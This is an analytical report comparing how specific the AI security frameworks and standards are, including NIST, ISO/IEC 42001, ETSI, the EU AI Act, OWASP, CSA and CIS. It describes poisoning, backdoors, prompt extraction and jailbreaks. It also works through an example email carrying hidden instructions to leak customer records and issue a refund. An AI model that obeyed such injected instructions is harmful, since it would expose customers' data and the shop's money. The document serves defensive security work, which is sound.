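# Security controls for AI systems: how specific the standards are, and how specific they need to be

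## What is a security control, and when is it specific enough to act on?

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation uses to protect a computer system and the information in it. Controls can be technical, such as encryption, or organisational, such as a rule that two people must approve a change. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for federal agencies, describes controls as protecting three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the information), integrity (nobody can alter it without permission) and availability (the system works when its users need it).

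Governments, standards bodies and companies now publish many frameworks for securing artificial intelligence. Most state goals and leave the reader to decide which controls to use, how strong to make them and how to test them. Whether a team can act on a framework depends on how much of this each requirement specifies.

### The parts of an AI system and the attacks on them

An AI system is a model together with its data, software, hardware, interfaces and connected tools. Much of the vocabulary for attacks on such systems comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues that NIST published in March 2025 as AI 100-2. It covers attacks that exploit the way models learn from data, and it gives each class of attack an identifier that other documents can cite, such as NISTAML.013 for data poisoning.

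Training data is what a model learns from. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some of it so that the model learns something the attacker wants. One possible result is a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase, and then makes it do what the attacker chose. Attackers can sometimes poison data without breaking into anything, because some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace what they serve. Attackers can also learn about the training data from a finished model, either by working out whether a given record was in the training set (membership inference) or by prompting the model until it reproduces passages (training data extraction).

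The weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model can do, and whoever copies them has the model. In model poisoning, an attacker changes the weights directly or offers other developers a pretrained model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found backdoors that survive further training by a downstream user. In model extraction, an attacker queries the model and infers details about it from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who recovered one layer of commercial language models this way.

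The training pipeline is the code, libraries and machines that turn data into weights. An attacker who can modify that code, or an open-source library it depends on, can plant a backdoor without changing the data.

The inference service is the running model that answers queries. Evasion attacks alter an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it, as when a vision system labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Energy-latency attacks slow the service down and increase its power use. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses the restrictions on what the model may produce.

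Prompts and retrieved content are the text that a language model reads while it works. Prompt extraction makes the model reveal its hidden instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, a handful of fixed queries recovered more than 60 percent of the hidden prompts. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read for someone else. This works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel.

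Tools and credentials become relevant with agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a model and carry out the actions it chooses. An attacker can hijack an agent by inserting instructions into material it reads, then use its permissions to run code or send out private data.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude conventional attacks on the underlying platform from their taxonomy, leaving them to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. One such attack is using a stolen administrator password to copy a model's weights off a server. A team that based its controls only on the AI attack classes could therefore miss the most straightforward way to steal a model.

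They also describe many of the known defences as empirical, meaning that engineers adopt them because they appear to work, and a new attack may undo them. They cite a theoretical result which implies that if a model has any probability of an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. This limits what a control can guarantee. A permission system can refuse to open a file for an account that is not on a list. A control for prompt injection can specify a test and a tolerable rate of successful attacks, and it can restrict what the model is able to reach when an attack succeeds, but it cannot yet guarantee that none will.

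### From outcome to assessment

An outcome is a result that an organisation must reach in whatever way it chooses, for example "outsiders cannot obtain the weights". A control is a safeguard that someone puts in place and someone else can check, such as a permission list on the storage that holds the weights. NIST similarly distinguishes requirements, which express obligations and protection needs, from the controls that organisations select to satisfy them. In ordinary use, "requirement" covers both.

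Many controls contain a parameter, which is a blank for the organisation to fill in. NIST's example is control AU-4, on storage for audit logs: "Allocate audit record storage capacity to accommodate [Assignment: organization-defined audit record retention requirements]." The organisation can fill some blanks with any value, but must fill others from a fixed list. The chosen value then becomes part of the control, and assessors judge the implementation against the completed sentence. Two companies can therefore both claim to meet AU-4 when one has storage for a week of logs and the other for seven years.

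A baseline is the minimum set of controls chosen from a catalogue for a class of systems. An overlay adjusts a baseline for one kind of system or use.

The last term is the assessment procedure, the steps and evidence an assessor uses to decide whether an organisation meets a control. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the assessor determines whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. A control can meet the first two conditions but not the third. For example, a permission list may exist, and the storage software may enforce it, while a backup copy of the same weights sits on an open server. Assessors examine documents and mechanisms, interview staff and run tests, and NIST defines levels for how deep they go and how large a sample they take. Assessment procedures can also leave details open, as in those for sensitive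 government information on non-federal systems, where NIST lets the customer set both levels.

### Six questions

Specificity is how far a requirement settles what a team would otherwise have to invent. Six questions bring out most of it.

1. Who acts? The answer should be a role that somebody holds. "The organisation" is nobody in particular.
2. On which component? "The model" might mean one file in production, or every backup and every half-trained copy as well.
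3. Doing what? Removing an account is an action. "Considering" or "addressing" a risk can end in a meeting.
4. How strongly? This calls for a number, a threshold or a named mechanism.
5. How often? Either an interval or an event that sets the work off will do.
6. With what proof? There should be a test or a record, and a result that would count as failure.

The list is a reading aid and, unlike the published measures of vagueness, yields no score. It does quickly show what a well-known control leaves unspecified. NIST's control AC-6, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, is the principle of least privilege, which means that users and the processes acting for them get only the access their assigned tasks require. That answers the third question, but the control gives no role, number, interval or test, and it could apply to any component.

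AC-6(7), a more detailed companion, deals with reviewing privileges that people already hold. In the wording given in Cloudaware's *AC-6(7) Least Privilege*, NIST leaves marked blanks for how often the review happens and which roles or classes of users it covers. The control also leaves open who carries out the review and what counts as evidence that someone still needs access, but it has no blanks for those decisions.

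Someone can also fill in a control's blank with wording that leaves the decision open. In a January 2026 draft outline for AI overlays, NIST (2026) proposes that teams would scan systems that use predictive AI for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment". A team can watch for the first two events, although it must decide what "significant" means, but the organisation still has to choose the interval.

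### One aim in five versions

Suppose a company runs a model whose weights fill 500 gigabytes (GB), and it wants to limit who can access them. The five versions of this control below are ordered from vaguest to most specific. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

> Version 1. Protect the model appropriately.

The team has to decide everything here, including what counts as part of "the model" and whom to protect it from. An assessor would have little basis for failing a company, because whatever the company has done may be what it considers appropriate.

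> Version 2. Only authorised people and services can read the model's weights.

This is an outcome. It names the component and the result, and an assessor could at least find a breach. The team still chooses the means and who counts as authorised, so a company that authorised all 3,000 of its employees would comply.

> Version 3. Give each person, training pipeline and inference service only the access to the weights that its task needs. Give each a separate identity, with no shared accounts.

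The wording follows the AC-6 guidance in NIST's draft outline, except that under the draft, organisations need only "consider" assigning separate identities. An engineer could start on this version today by listing and closing shared accounts. But the team must still decide who judges what a task "needs", how often to revisit that judgement and how to show that the arrangement works.

> Version 4. [Role] approves read access to the weights for at most [number] people and [number] services, reviews the list every [interval], and removes any account without a current need.

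Most of the decisions are now visible, which helps because a manager can see four blanks and ask who will fill them. But the wording doesn't stop a team from filling them badly, for example with "at most 5,000 people" and a review "every ten years". The team also has to devise its own test.

> **Version 5.** The head of model infrastructure approves a list of at most 12 people and 4 services that can read the stored copies of the production weights, including backups. Each person signs in with a hardware security key. A second person on the list approves any transfer out of the production network that would bring an account's total for the day above 1 GB. Every 30 days the security lead reviews the list and, within one working day, removes any account that does not currently need access. Every 90 days a tester from outside both teams tries to read the weights from 20 accounts that are not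 on the list, and tries to send 2 GB out from a listed account without a second person's approval. The control fails if any attempt succeeds or is missing from the access log.

All six questions have answers. The team still has to choose the twelve people and the storage software and decide what counts as "current need", since no wording removes judgement altogether. This version also still needs a deadline for repairs after a failed test. But two competent teams given this version would build recognisably the same thing, and an outside assessor could tell whether they had.

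### Specificity, strength and coverage

A precise requirement can still be weak. If the transfer limit in version 5 were changed from "would take one account above 1 GB in a day" to "is larger than 1 GB", it would be just as specific. But one of the twelve could then copy the whole model in 500 transfers of 1 GB each, perhaps in an afternoon, without ever needing a second approval. Under the daily limit, the same theft would take 500 days and have to go unnoticed through sixteen monthly reviews. The quarterly test would not reveal the difference, because the tester tries a single 2 GB transfer, which both rules block.

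A control's strength also depends on the attacker. In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)*, an assessment is meant to check that controls are robust and broad enough for the threat actors the organisation has identified. Hardware keys for twelve people may well stop a criminal with a stolen password, but they would do much less against a foreign intelligence service that had recruited two of the twelve, since one could approve the other's transfers.

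Coverage is the share of relevant threats or components that a document addresses at all. Version 5 has very little coverage. It misses attackers who extract information about the model through ordinary queries, without opening the weight files, and training data that was poisoned before the weights were stored. In contrast, "secure the data, weights, pipeline, service, prompts and tools throughout the life cycle" covers almost everything but answers only the second of the six questions. A document can also describe attacks precisely and still leave important decisions open. Vassilev and colleagues carefully name dozens of attack classes, but they don't recommend how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because they think that depends on the context.

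Operational usefulness depends on all of these and also on clear priorities among controls. It is the extent to which a team can implement, prioritise and test a requirement without inventing its content. A small team with fifty controls as detailed as version 5 would still need to know which to put in place first. NIST states that the order of the controls in its catalogue does not indicate their priority.

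## What do the general frameworks, management standards and laws ask for?

The main documents are easy to compare against a single need. Suppose a company is training a language model on ten million web pages that it scrapes itself and 50,000 labelled examples that it buys from a supplier. It wants to keep poisoned data out of the training set. An attacker could change a web page before the company scrapes it, alter the labelled examples while the supplier holds them, or break into the company's storage and edit the files there.

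A safeguard that works against one of these attacks may be useless against another. The company can protect stored files by limiting who can write to them and by keeping a hash of each one, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes whenever they do. But if a page was already malicious when the scraper fetched it, the hash will only show that it hasn't changed since. The company then has to inspect the content, choose its sources more carefully, or at least keep records that let it find and remove the page later.

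### Voluntary frameworks

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0), published in January 2023, is the broadest of the documents. Despite the name, it is separate from NIST's older Risk Management Framework for federal systems. NIST wrote it for voluntary use by any organisation that builds or uses AI. It covers trustworthiness as a whole, so security is one of several concerns, along with fairness, privacy and explainability.

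The AI RMF consists of numbered outcomes and lists data poisoning among the common security concerns. MEASURE 2.7 is the outcome closest to the company's need. Under it, an organisation evaluates the security and resilience of its AI system and documents the results. MANAGE 3.1 adds regular monitoring of risks from third-party resources, which would include the 50,000 bought examples. A team that follows both has a reason to look into poisoning and will document what it finds, but it still has to design the test, decide how often to run it and decide what result would stop a release.

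NIST's online Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. For MEASURE 2.7, these include security metrics and red-team exercises, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. These suggestions are more useful for deciding what to do, although NIST says the Playbook is not a checklist. Red-teaming is a weak way to find a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger that activates it.

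Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, describe the AI RMF as a broad guide to responsible use that points to other NIST frameworks for managing cybersecurity risk, so it would be unfair to judge it as a security manual. They also noted in December 2025 that NIST was revising the AI RMF under the US government's AI Action Plan. The changes the plan called for, such as removing references to misinformation and climate change, are unrelated to poisoning.

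Their own document, a preliminary draft numbered NIST IR 8596, is much closer to the company's problem. It starts from the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, NIST's list of 106 outcomes for any cybersecurity programme, and adds considerations specific to AI. It also gives each outcome a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). The priorities come in three columns, for securing AI systems, for using AI in cyber defence and for resisting attackers who use AI. The company's model belongs in the first column, where several entries bear on poisoned data:

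- **GV.SC-01**, on supply chains (priority 2): "data provenance should be weighted just as heavily as software and hardware origin". Provenance is the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since.
- **ID.AM-07**, on data inventories (priority 1): "Maintain provenance of AI datasets." The team should also track how its software transforms the data during training, and treat unexplained modifications as a possible sign of poisoning.
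- **PR.DS-01**, on stored data (priority 1): the usual protections apply, namely "encryption and data backups".
- **PR.DS-11**, on backups (priority 2): keep protected and regularly tested copies of "clean training datasets" and validated model versions, so that the company can recover quickly from poisoning.

An engineer could start work on these, especially the inventory. But encryption doesn't help if a page was already malicious when it arrived, and backing up clean data requires knowing which data is clean. GV.SC-01 does include an instruction to verify the integrity of training data to detect and prevent poisoning. The instruction is in the column for AI used in cyber defence, though a team training any other model could also use it.

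The same entry gives an unusually concrete example, in which a model monitors a network for intruders and keeps learning from each day's activity. An attacker repeatedly does something that sets off the alarm but causes no damage, until the model learns to treat this behaviour as a false alarm and stops reporting it. The attacker can then use the same behaviour in a real attack. Megas and colleagues say the remedy is either to forbid this kind of continuous learning or to validate the datasets. A team can forbid continuous learning by changing a setting, but to validate the datasets it needs to know what a valid dataset looks like, which is the hard part of the problem.

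The priorities give organisations a suggested starting point, which NIST's control catalogue lacks. For the company, the data inventory ranks ahead of the backups. Megas and colleagues call the ranking subjective, based on observation and expert judgement, and expect organisations to adjust it.

The law firm Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) describes the NIST draft as voluntary for most organisations and as a set of considerations, with no particular requirements. It adds that New York's financial regulator already expects the firms it supervises to consider AI when they assess risk under its binding cybersecurity rules, and suggests that the draft could help them do so. A bank might then adopt ID.AM-07, even though it is voluntary, because it expects an examiner to ask about training data.

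The preliminary draft by Megas and colleagues may change a good deal. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and in March its publication page listed no later version. NIST had planned to release an initial public draft during 2026. NIST is also writing control overlays for AI, which it intends as the more detailed companion.

### Management standards and certification

A company that wants a certificate to show its customers is more likely to turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. Adoption is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

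Section A.7 of the standard's Annex A lists controls for data. Under A.7.5, the organisation defines and documents a process for recording the provenance of its data. Under A.7.4, it sets requirements for data quality and makes sure that the data meets them. Both controls could help against poisoning, but the organisation decides how much detail a provenance record needs and whether "quality" includes a search for malicious examples.

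The organisation also does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. Clause 6.1.2 requires it to assess its AI risks using a method it has defined. Under clause 6.1.3, it then chooses how to treat those risks, compares its chosen controls with Annex A to check that it has not missed any necessary ones, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls and the reasons for including or excluding each one.

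In a certification audit, an independent auditor usually begins by reviewing the documents, including what part of the business the management system covers, how the organisation assesses risk and its statement of applicability. In a second stage, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system operates as described. The organisation must also have carried out internal audits and management reviews and followed up the problems they found. If it passes, the certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter surveillance audits in between.

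Two firms with very different defences against data poisoning could both pass. Firm A rates poisoning as a serious risk. It hashes every file on arrival, has two people approve each new source, and trains a small trial model on each new batch to look for odd behaviour before adding the batch to the main set. Firm B rates poisoning as unlikely because it has used the same supplier for years. Its provenance process is a spreadsheet with the supplier's name and the delivery date. Each firm has a risk assessment, a justified choice of controls and records showing that staff follow the process, so the auditor can certify both. But an attacker who had got into the supplier's systems would probably find it much easier to poison Firm B's data.

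The audit can catch some failures. If Firm B had promised a monthly check of its spreadsheet and skipped four months, the auditor should record a nonconformity, which the firm would have to correct. A competent auditor may also refuse to accept a risk assessment that ignores an obvious threat, and a firm in which nobody had ever considered where the training data came from would struggle to pass. ISO and IEC wrote the standard for managing AI in organisations of every size, so it makes sense to check that the organisation makes decisions and carries them out. A customer worried about poisoning is likely to want different information, and would learn more from the statement of applicability and the scope of the certificate, which may cover only one product or department.

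### Provisions on the data itself

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, puts requirements directly on how companies handle data and models. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Compliance is voluntary for companies unless a customer, a contract or some other rule requires it. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any directive or regulation.

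ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and most provisions name the party that has to act. Developers create or adapt a model, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control the data's permissions and integrity. The company in the example is a Developer and probably a Data Custodian. These roles identify which business in a supply chain is responsible, which the NIST documents mostly leave open, but they don't identify which employee does the work.

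Provision 5.2.1-4.1 comes closest to keeping out poisoned data. Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators "shall apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs", and must do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. The provision specifies an actor, a component, an action and an event that triggers a repeat, but no method or threshold. A team could remove duplicates and broken files without checking for malicious content and still arguably comply.

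For data from public sources, ETSI relies more on records, because "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". Provision 5.2.4-2 requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that the record include at least the source, such as the address of the scraped page, and the date and time of collection.

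Those two fields help a company respond when a source turns out to have been compromised. Suppose that in June a researcher reports that an attacker took over a certain domain on 3 February. With addresses and times on file, the company can list every page it fetched from the domain after that date, remove those pages and decide whether to retrain. If it recorded only "web crawl, first half of the year", it would have to treat everything from the domain as suspect, and it might not be able to find those pages. Yet the detailed record is only recommended (a "should"), and a Developer might meet the requirement (the "shall") with a much vaguer one.

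The record also wouldn't reveal that an intruder had edited a stored page, because the address and collection time would stay the same. A hash would show the change. ETSI requires Developers to publish hashes for model components that they make available to others (5.2.4-1.2), but has no equivalent provision for training data. The company would have to infer the need for hashes from 5.2.1-2, a general requirement to have tools that "track, authenticate, manage version control and secure" its assets. Provision 5.2.2-3 helps keep the intruder out by requiring separate development environments with technical controls and least privilege.

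Two further provisions mention poisoning by name, both as recommendations. Threat modelling should cover it (5.1.3-1), and System Operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour it may have caused (5.4.2-2). System Operators may consider cost and their own risk tolerance when deciding which controls to apply (5.1.3-1.3).

The ETSI standard sets no pass mark for any of this. It lists a separate document on conformance assessment, TS 104 216, and a guide with examples of implementation, TR 104 128, as useful references, but conformance requires neither. This fits the standard's stated aim of providing a baseline of "targeted high-level principles and provisions" for many kinds of AI system. Even so, a data team could turn this standard into a list of tasks more quickly than any of the other four documents.

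### The EU AI Act and its unfinished standard

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only text in the comparison that legally binds companies. It applies to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for recruitment and credit scoring and AI in certain regulated products. The provider must comply, meaning the business that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Separate articles and a code of practice cover general-purpose models, so Article 15 would apply to the example company only if it sold its model as part of a high-risk system.

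Paragraph 5 requires such systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks such as manipulation of the training data set. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) repeats the quoted wording in its scope. The provider's duty therefore continues after training, because it must also detect poisoning and deal with the consequences. But the paragraph does not specify any measures, and the solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. The provider must describe its cybersecurity measures in technical documentation and put the system through a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for most of the listed uses.

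In EU product law, the legislature often deliberately sets only essential requirements and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies, which write it at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use other means, but must then show that they are good enough.

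CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, dated May 2026, is intended for Article 15(5). Its clause on data poisoning has a subclause for each of the Act's five verbs: prevent (10.1.1), detect (10.1.2), respond (10.1.3), resolve (10.1.4) and control (10.1.5). "Control" here covers measures that limit the consequences of an attack, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in security. Other clauses deal with the points in the life cycle that trigger work (11.2), tests of resistance to poisoning (11.4) and acceptance criteria (11.9). Article 15 does not cover these subjects, and CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. If the final version contains criteria that a real system could fail, providers will have a way to show that their solutions are adequate, which none of the other documents gives them.

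The draft's introduction limits it in two ways. Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible while so many defences are immature, but an assessor then has to judge an argument when there might otherwise have been a test result. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, so it covers the poisoned web page but leaves the protection of the company's storage against intruders largely to other standards. Its definition of data poisoning is broader than the example needs, because it includes documents that a model retrieves while running.

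CEN-CENELEC warns that the draft may change without notice and should not be called a European Standard. Germany's standards body, DIN, invited public comments until 15 July 2026 on its edition of the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). CEN-CENELEC adapted the draft's definition of poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090, an international guide to security threats against AI systems, which it still cited as a draft in May 2026.

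The legal deadline has also moved. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider that starts work in October 2026 therefore has more than a year before the duties apply, but only a draft to consult on what would satisfy them.

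### The answers side by side

The table applies the six questions to the clauses discussed above, considering only the need to keep poisoned data out of training. It leaves out prEN 18282, whose text may still change.

| Question | AI RMF 1.0 and Playbook | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cyber AI Profile draft (Megas and colleagues) | EN 304 223 (ETSI) | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
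| Who acts? | The organisation | The organisation, which assigns its own roles | The organisation | A named type of business, but no particular employee | The provider |
| On which component? | The AI system as a whole, and third-party resources | Data for AI systems | Training datasets, their metadata and backups | Training data, with extra rules for public sources | The training data set |
| Doing what? | Evaluate security and document it; optional red-teaming | Run a provenance process and set quality requirements | Record provenance, encrypt, back up | Check, sanitise and document sources | Five kinds of measure, none of them named |
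| How strongly? | Open | The organisation decides | Open | Recommended minimum fields for the source record; otherwise open | "Appropriate" to circumstances and risks |
| How often? | Regular monitoring of third-party resources, with no interval | Audits and reviews at intervals the organisation plans | Regular tests of backups, with no interval | Checks repeated after certain model revisions | Throughout the life cycle, with no interval |
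| With what proof? | Documented evaluation, with no failing result | Evidence that the process runs | Open | Source records; assessment guidance in a separate document | Technical documentation and a conformity assessment, with no pass mark |

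## Which documents give controls that a team can implement and test?

The five documents in the table mostly don't specify a result that a real system could fail. Three other organisations have tried to go further. OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its guidance on web security, publishes an AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a set of requirements for testers to check. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, pairs a large catalogue of controls with instructions for auditors. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US non-profit, has extended its general security controls to language models and agents. AISVS is probably the most useful to an engineer, although OWASP also leaves the team to set the most important values.

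Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' emails. The assistant can look up customer records, send messages and issue refunds. An attacker with a customer account emails about a late parcel and hides two instructions in the message: reply with the details of the last 200 customers, and refund $900 to a new card. Nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore such instructions, so the shop assumes that the assistant will one day obey them and wants controls that limit the damage.

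### Lists of attacks

The shop's engineers would probably first come across the problem in a list of threats. OWASP (2026) has just published a new edition of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs). According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, and "excessive agency" (giving a system more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs) is third. OWASP (2025) has a separate Top 10 for agents, with codes such as ASI01 for hijacking an agent's goal and ASI02 for misusing its tools. The agent list links several entries to real incidents, including EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an office assistant leak data. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems.

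These lists help people recognise attacks and agree on what to call them. A tester can write "ASI01" in a report and the reader will know what kind of attack worked. The 2026 edition also maps to ATLAS and NIST's documents, so teams using different lists can tell when they mean the same thing. OWASP drew on thousands of real incidents for the new edition, so it is a reasonable guide to where to look first.

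But a company can't pass or fail an entry in a threat list. The shop can learn from "Excessive agency" that its assistant may have too much power, but it still has to decide whether too much means a $40 refund or a $400 one. The same attack also requires different safeguards in different systems. A chatbot with no tools may need little more than a check on its answers, while an agent that runs a warehouse needs limits on what it can move. Entries usually include suggested mitigations, and each team picks the ones that fit. OWASP describes the two Top 10 lists as awareness documents and points to AISVS for the detailed controls.

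### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP modelled AISVS on its older standard for web applications, with the stated aim that a team can implement every requirement and a tester can verify it. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, from training data to monitoring. Level 1 requirements apply to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 to high-value targets such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production. The shop's assistant belongs at Level 2 because it reads personal data. A companion wiki lists the attacks each requirement addresses, the audit steps and evidence for it, and any known weaknesses in the available tools.

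OWASP drafted the chapter on agents before the 1.0 release as *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*. Requirement 9.6.1 in that draft, at Level 1, fits the shop's need closely. It calls for policies that

> "restrict which tools an agent may invoke, which parameter values it may supply"

The runtime, the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests, has to block anything that breaks these policies. The shop's policy could limit the refund tool to payments of at most $40, made only to the card the customer originally used. When the hijacked assistant requests $900 to a new card, the runtime blocks the payment.

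The evidence would be the policy file, a log of refused requests and the result of a test. The tester can send the runtime the request that a hijacked model would make and check whether the money moves, without having to trick the model. The result doesn't depend on how easily the model is tricked, so the shop can repeat the test after every update and compare the results. This works only if the model doesn't decide whether the request is allowed. Requirement 9.6.4 in the draft, at Level 2, covers this by requiring all access decisions to be made by application logic or a policy engine, "never by the AI model itself".

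OWASP lets the shop choose the $40 figure. A policy that allowed refunds of $10,000 to any card would also restrict parameter values, so a tester who checked only that the runtime enforced the policy would have to pass it.

The choice of which parameters to restrict matters just as much. The assistant could still leak other customers' details under a rule that lets it message only the customer who wrote in, because in this case that customer is the attacker. The shop also needs to limit which records the assistant can read while it handles his email. The draft lists "data scopes" only as an example of what a policy under 9.6.1 might restrict. Requirement 9.6.2, at Level 2, is firmer because it requires the runtime to carry a user's identity and permissions along when an agent acts for that user, and to enforce them at every later step. A shop that stopped at Level 1 could easily miss this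 protection.

The draft also has a Level 1 requirement (9.2.1) that the runtime "blocks privileged or irreversible actions" until a person approves them. The examples include financial transfers and "external notifications". The shop has to decide whether an ordinary reply to a customer is an external notification. If it is, an employee must approve every reply, and the assistant saves much less work. If it isn't, the assistant could leak data in a reply that nobody has approved.

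Several Level 2 requirements then protect the approval itself. The employee must see the action with nothing cut off, and the approval must be valid only for that exact action and expire after a set time. These requirements stop an attacker from getting approval for a $9 refund and using it for a $900 one. They do little about an employee who has 300 requests to review and approves them all without reading them.

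OWASP edited the chapter before release. Beard says in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the finished version covers human approval for high-impact actions, isolation of tools, authorisation at runtime and a way to shut the agent down. The draft required an agent's credentials to be replaced on a defined schedule and whenever there were signs of compromise, with rapid revocation. The corresponding requirement in version 1.0, C9.4.3, reads in full: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." This is easier to check because it covers one thing, but replacing the credentials every five years would satisfy it.

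### The Cloud Security Alliance's matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) published its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) in July 2025 with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The current version has 247, also in 18 domains, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026). CSA built the matrix on its existing catalogue for cloud services, so it covers data centres and staff as well as models. It also gives separate guidance to five kinds of organisation, including model providers, application providers and customers who use AI. If the shop rents its assistant from a company that connects models to business tools, CSA would call that company an orchestrated service provider.

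The control closest to the shop's need is AIS-11, which reads in full:

> "Establish security boundaries for agents."

On its own, this control is about as vague as "protect the model appropriately". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) adds the detail, with seven steps for auditors to follow. Auditors review how the provider maps each agent to its roles, interfaces and permitted domains. They confirm that each agent runs in an isolated environment, with its own narrowly scoped access tokens and a limit on how often it can call its tools. They also simulate a misbehaving agent to see whether the provider can freeze, disable or contain it.

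A provider could satisfy most of this with configuration files, a permissions table and a record of the simulation. The simulation is valuable because it could reveal problems such as a shutdown procedure that depends on one engineer, who may be away. But CSA doesn't say how many scenarios to run, how quickly the provider must stop the agent or how many tool calls are too many.

A limit on the number of calls would give the shop only limited protection. If the assistant can make only ten refunds an hour, an attacker can't empty the account overnight, but this attacker needs just one refund of $900, and one message could contain all 200 customers' details. None of the seven steps has the auditor check whether the refund tool limits the amount or whether a person approves large payments. CSA tells auditors to apply professional judgement, so some auditors might ask about these things and others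 might not. A provider that had read only the five words of the control would have little idea what its auditor would want.

Neighbouring controls partly fill the gap. AIS-09 and AIS-10 have providers validate, filter or block harmful inputs and outputs "according to organisational policies", so the shop or its provider still has to write the policy. AIS-13 is more specific about isolation. It has providers run AI tools in sandboxes, closed-off environments that keep a tool away from critical systems. A sandbox would keep a hijacked tool out of the shop's payroll, but it wouldn't stop the refund, because the refund tool needs access to the payment system.

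CSA also maps its controls to other frameworks. Bregkou reports "no gap" with ISO/IEC 42001 for 145 of the 247 controls, but for only 18 with NIST's AI RMF and its companion document on generative AI. She says the low NIST figure is expected because NIST covers infrastructure security in other publications. She describes ISO/IEC 42001 as setting high-level objectives and CSA's matrix as explaining how to carry them out, so even matching controls can differ in detail.

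### The CIS companion guides

CIS instead adapted controls that many organisations already use. In version 8.1 of its Critical Security Controls, CIS sets some of the values that NIST leaves to the organisation. For example, it tells enterprises to disable accounts that nobody has used for 45 days and to review access rights at least once a year.

CIS (2026) worked with the security companies Astrix and Cequence on three guides, released on 20 April, that extend these controls to AI. One covers language models, one covers agents, and one covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to external tools and data (CIS, *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide*, 2026). The shop would need all three, since its assistant is a language model that acts through tools, but the agent guide is the most relevant. CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion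 Guide* (2026) lists unauthorised actions and data leakage as risks, and the attacker's email would cause both.

In CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior*, the aim at the agent layer is that

> "autonomy, tool execution, and decision‑making must be governed"

This is an outcome, and the underlying controls describe some of the actions needed to achieve it. Under version 8.1, an enterprise documents the access rights each role needs and regularly checks that nobody has more. The shop could treat its assistant as a role, list the systems it can reach, and record who reviewed the list and when. An assessor could compare the list with the assistant's actual permissions and fail the shop if they differed.

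Role-based access usually controls whether the assistant may use the refund tool, not how much it may refund. The assistant needs the tool for honest customers, so the shop would grant access, and the $900 refund would go through unless the shop had set a separate limit. An annual review is also infrequent for a system that may get a new tool every month. The shop would have to choose a shorter interval itself, or review access each time it connects something new.

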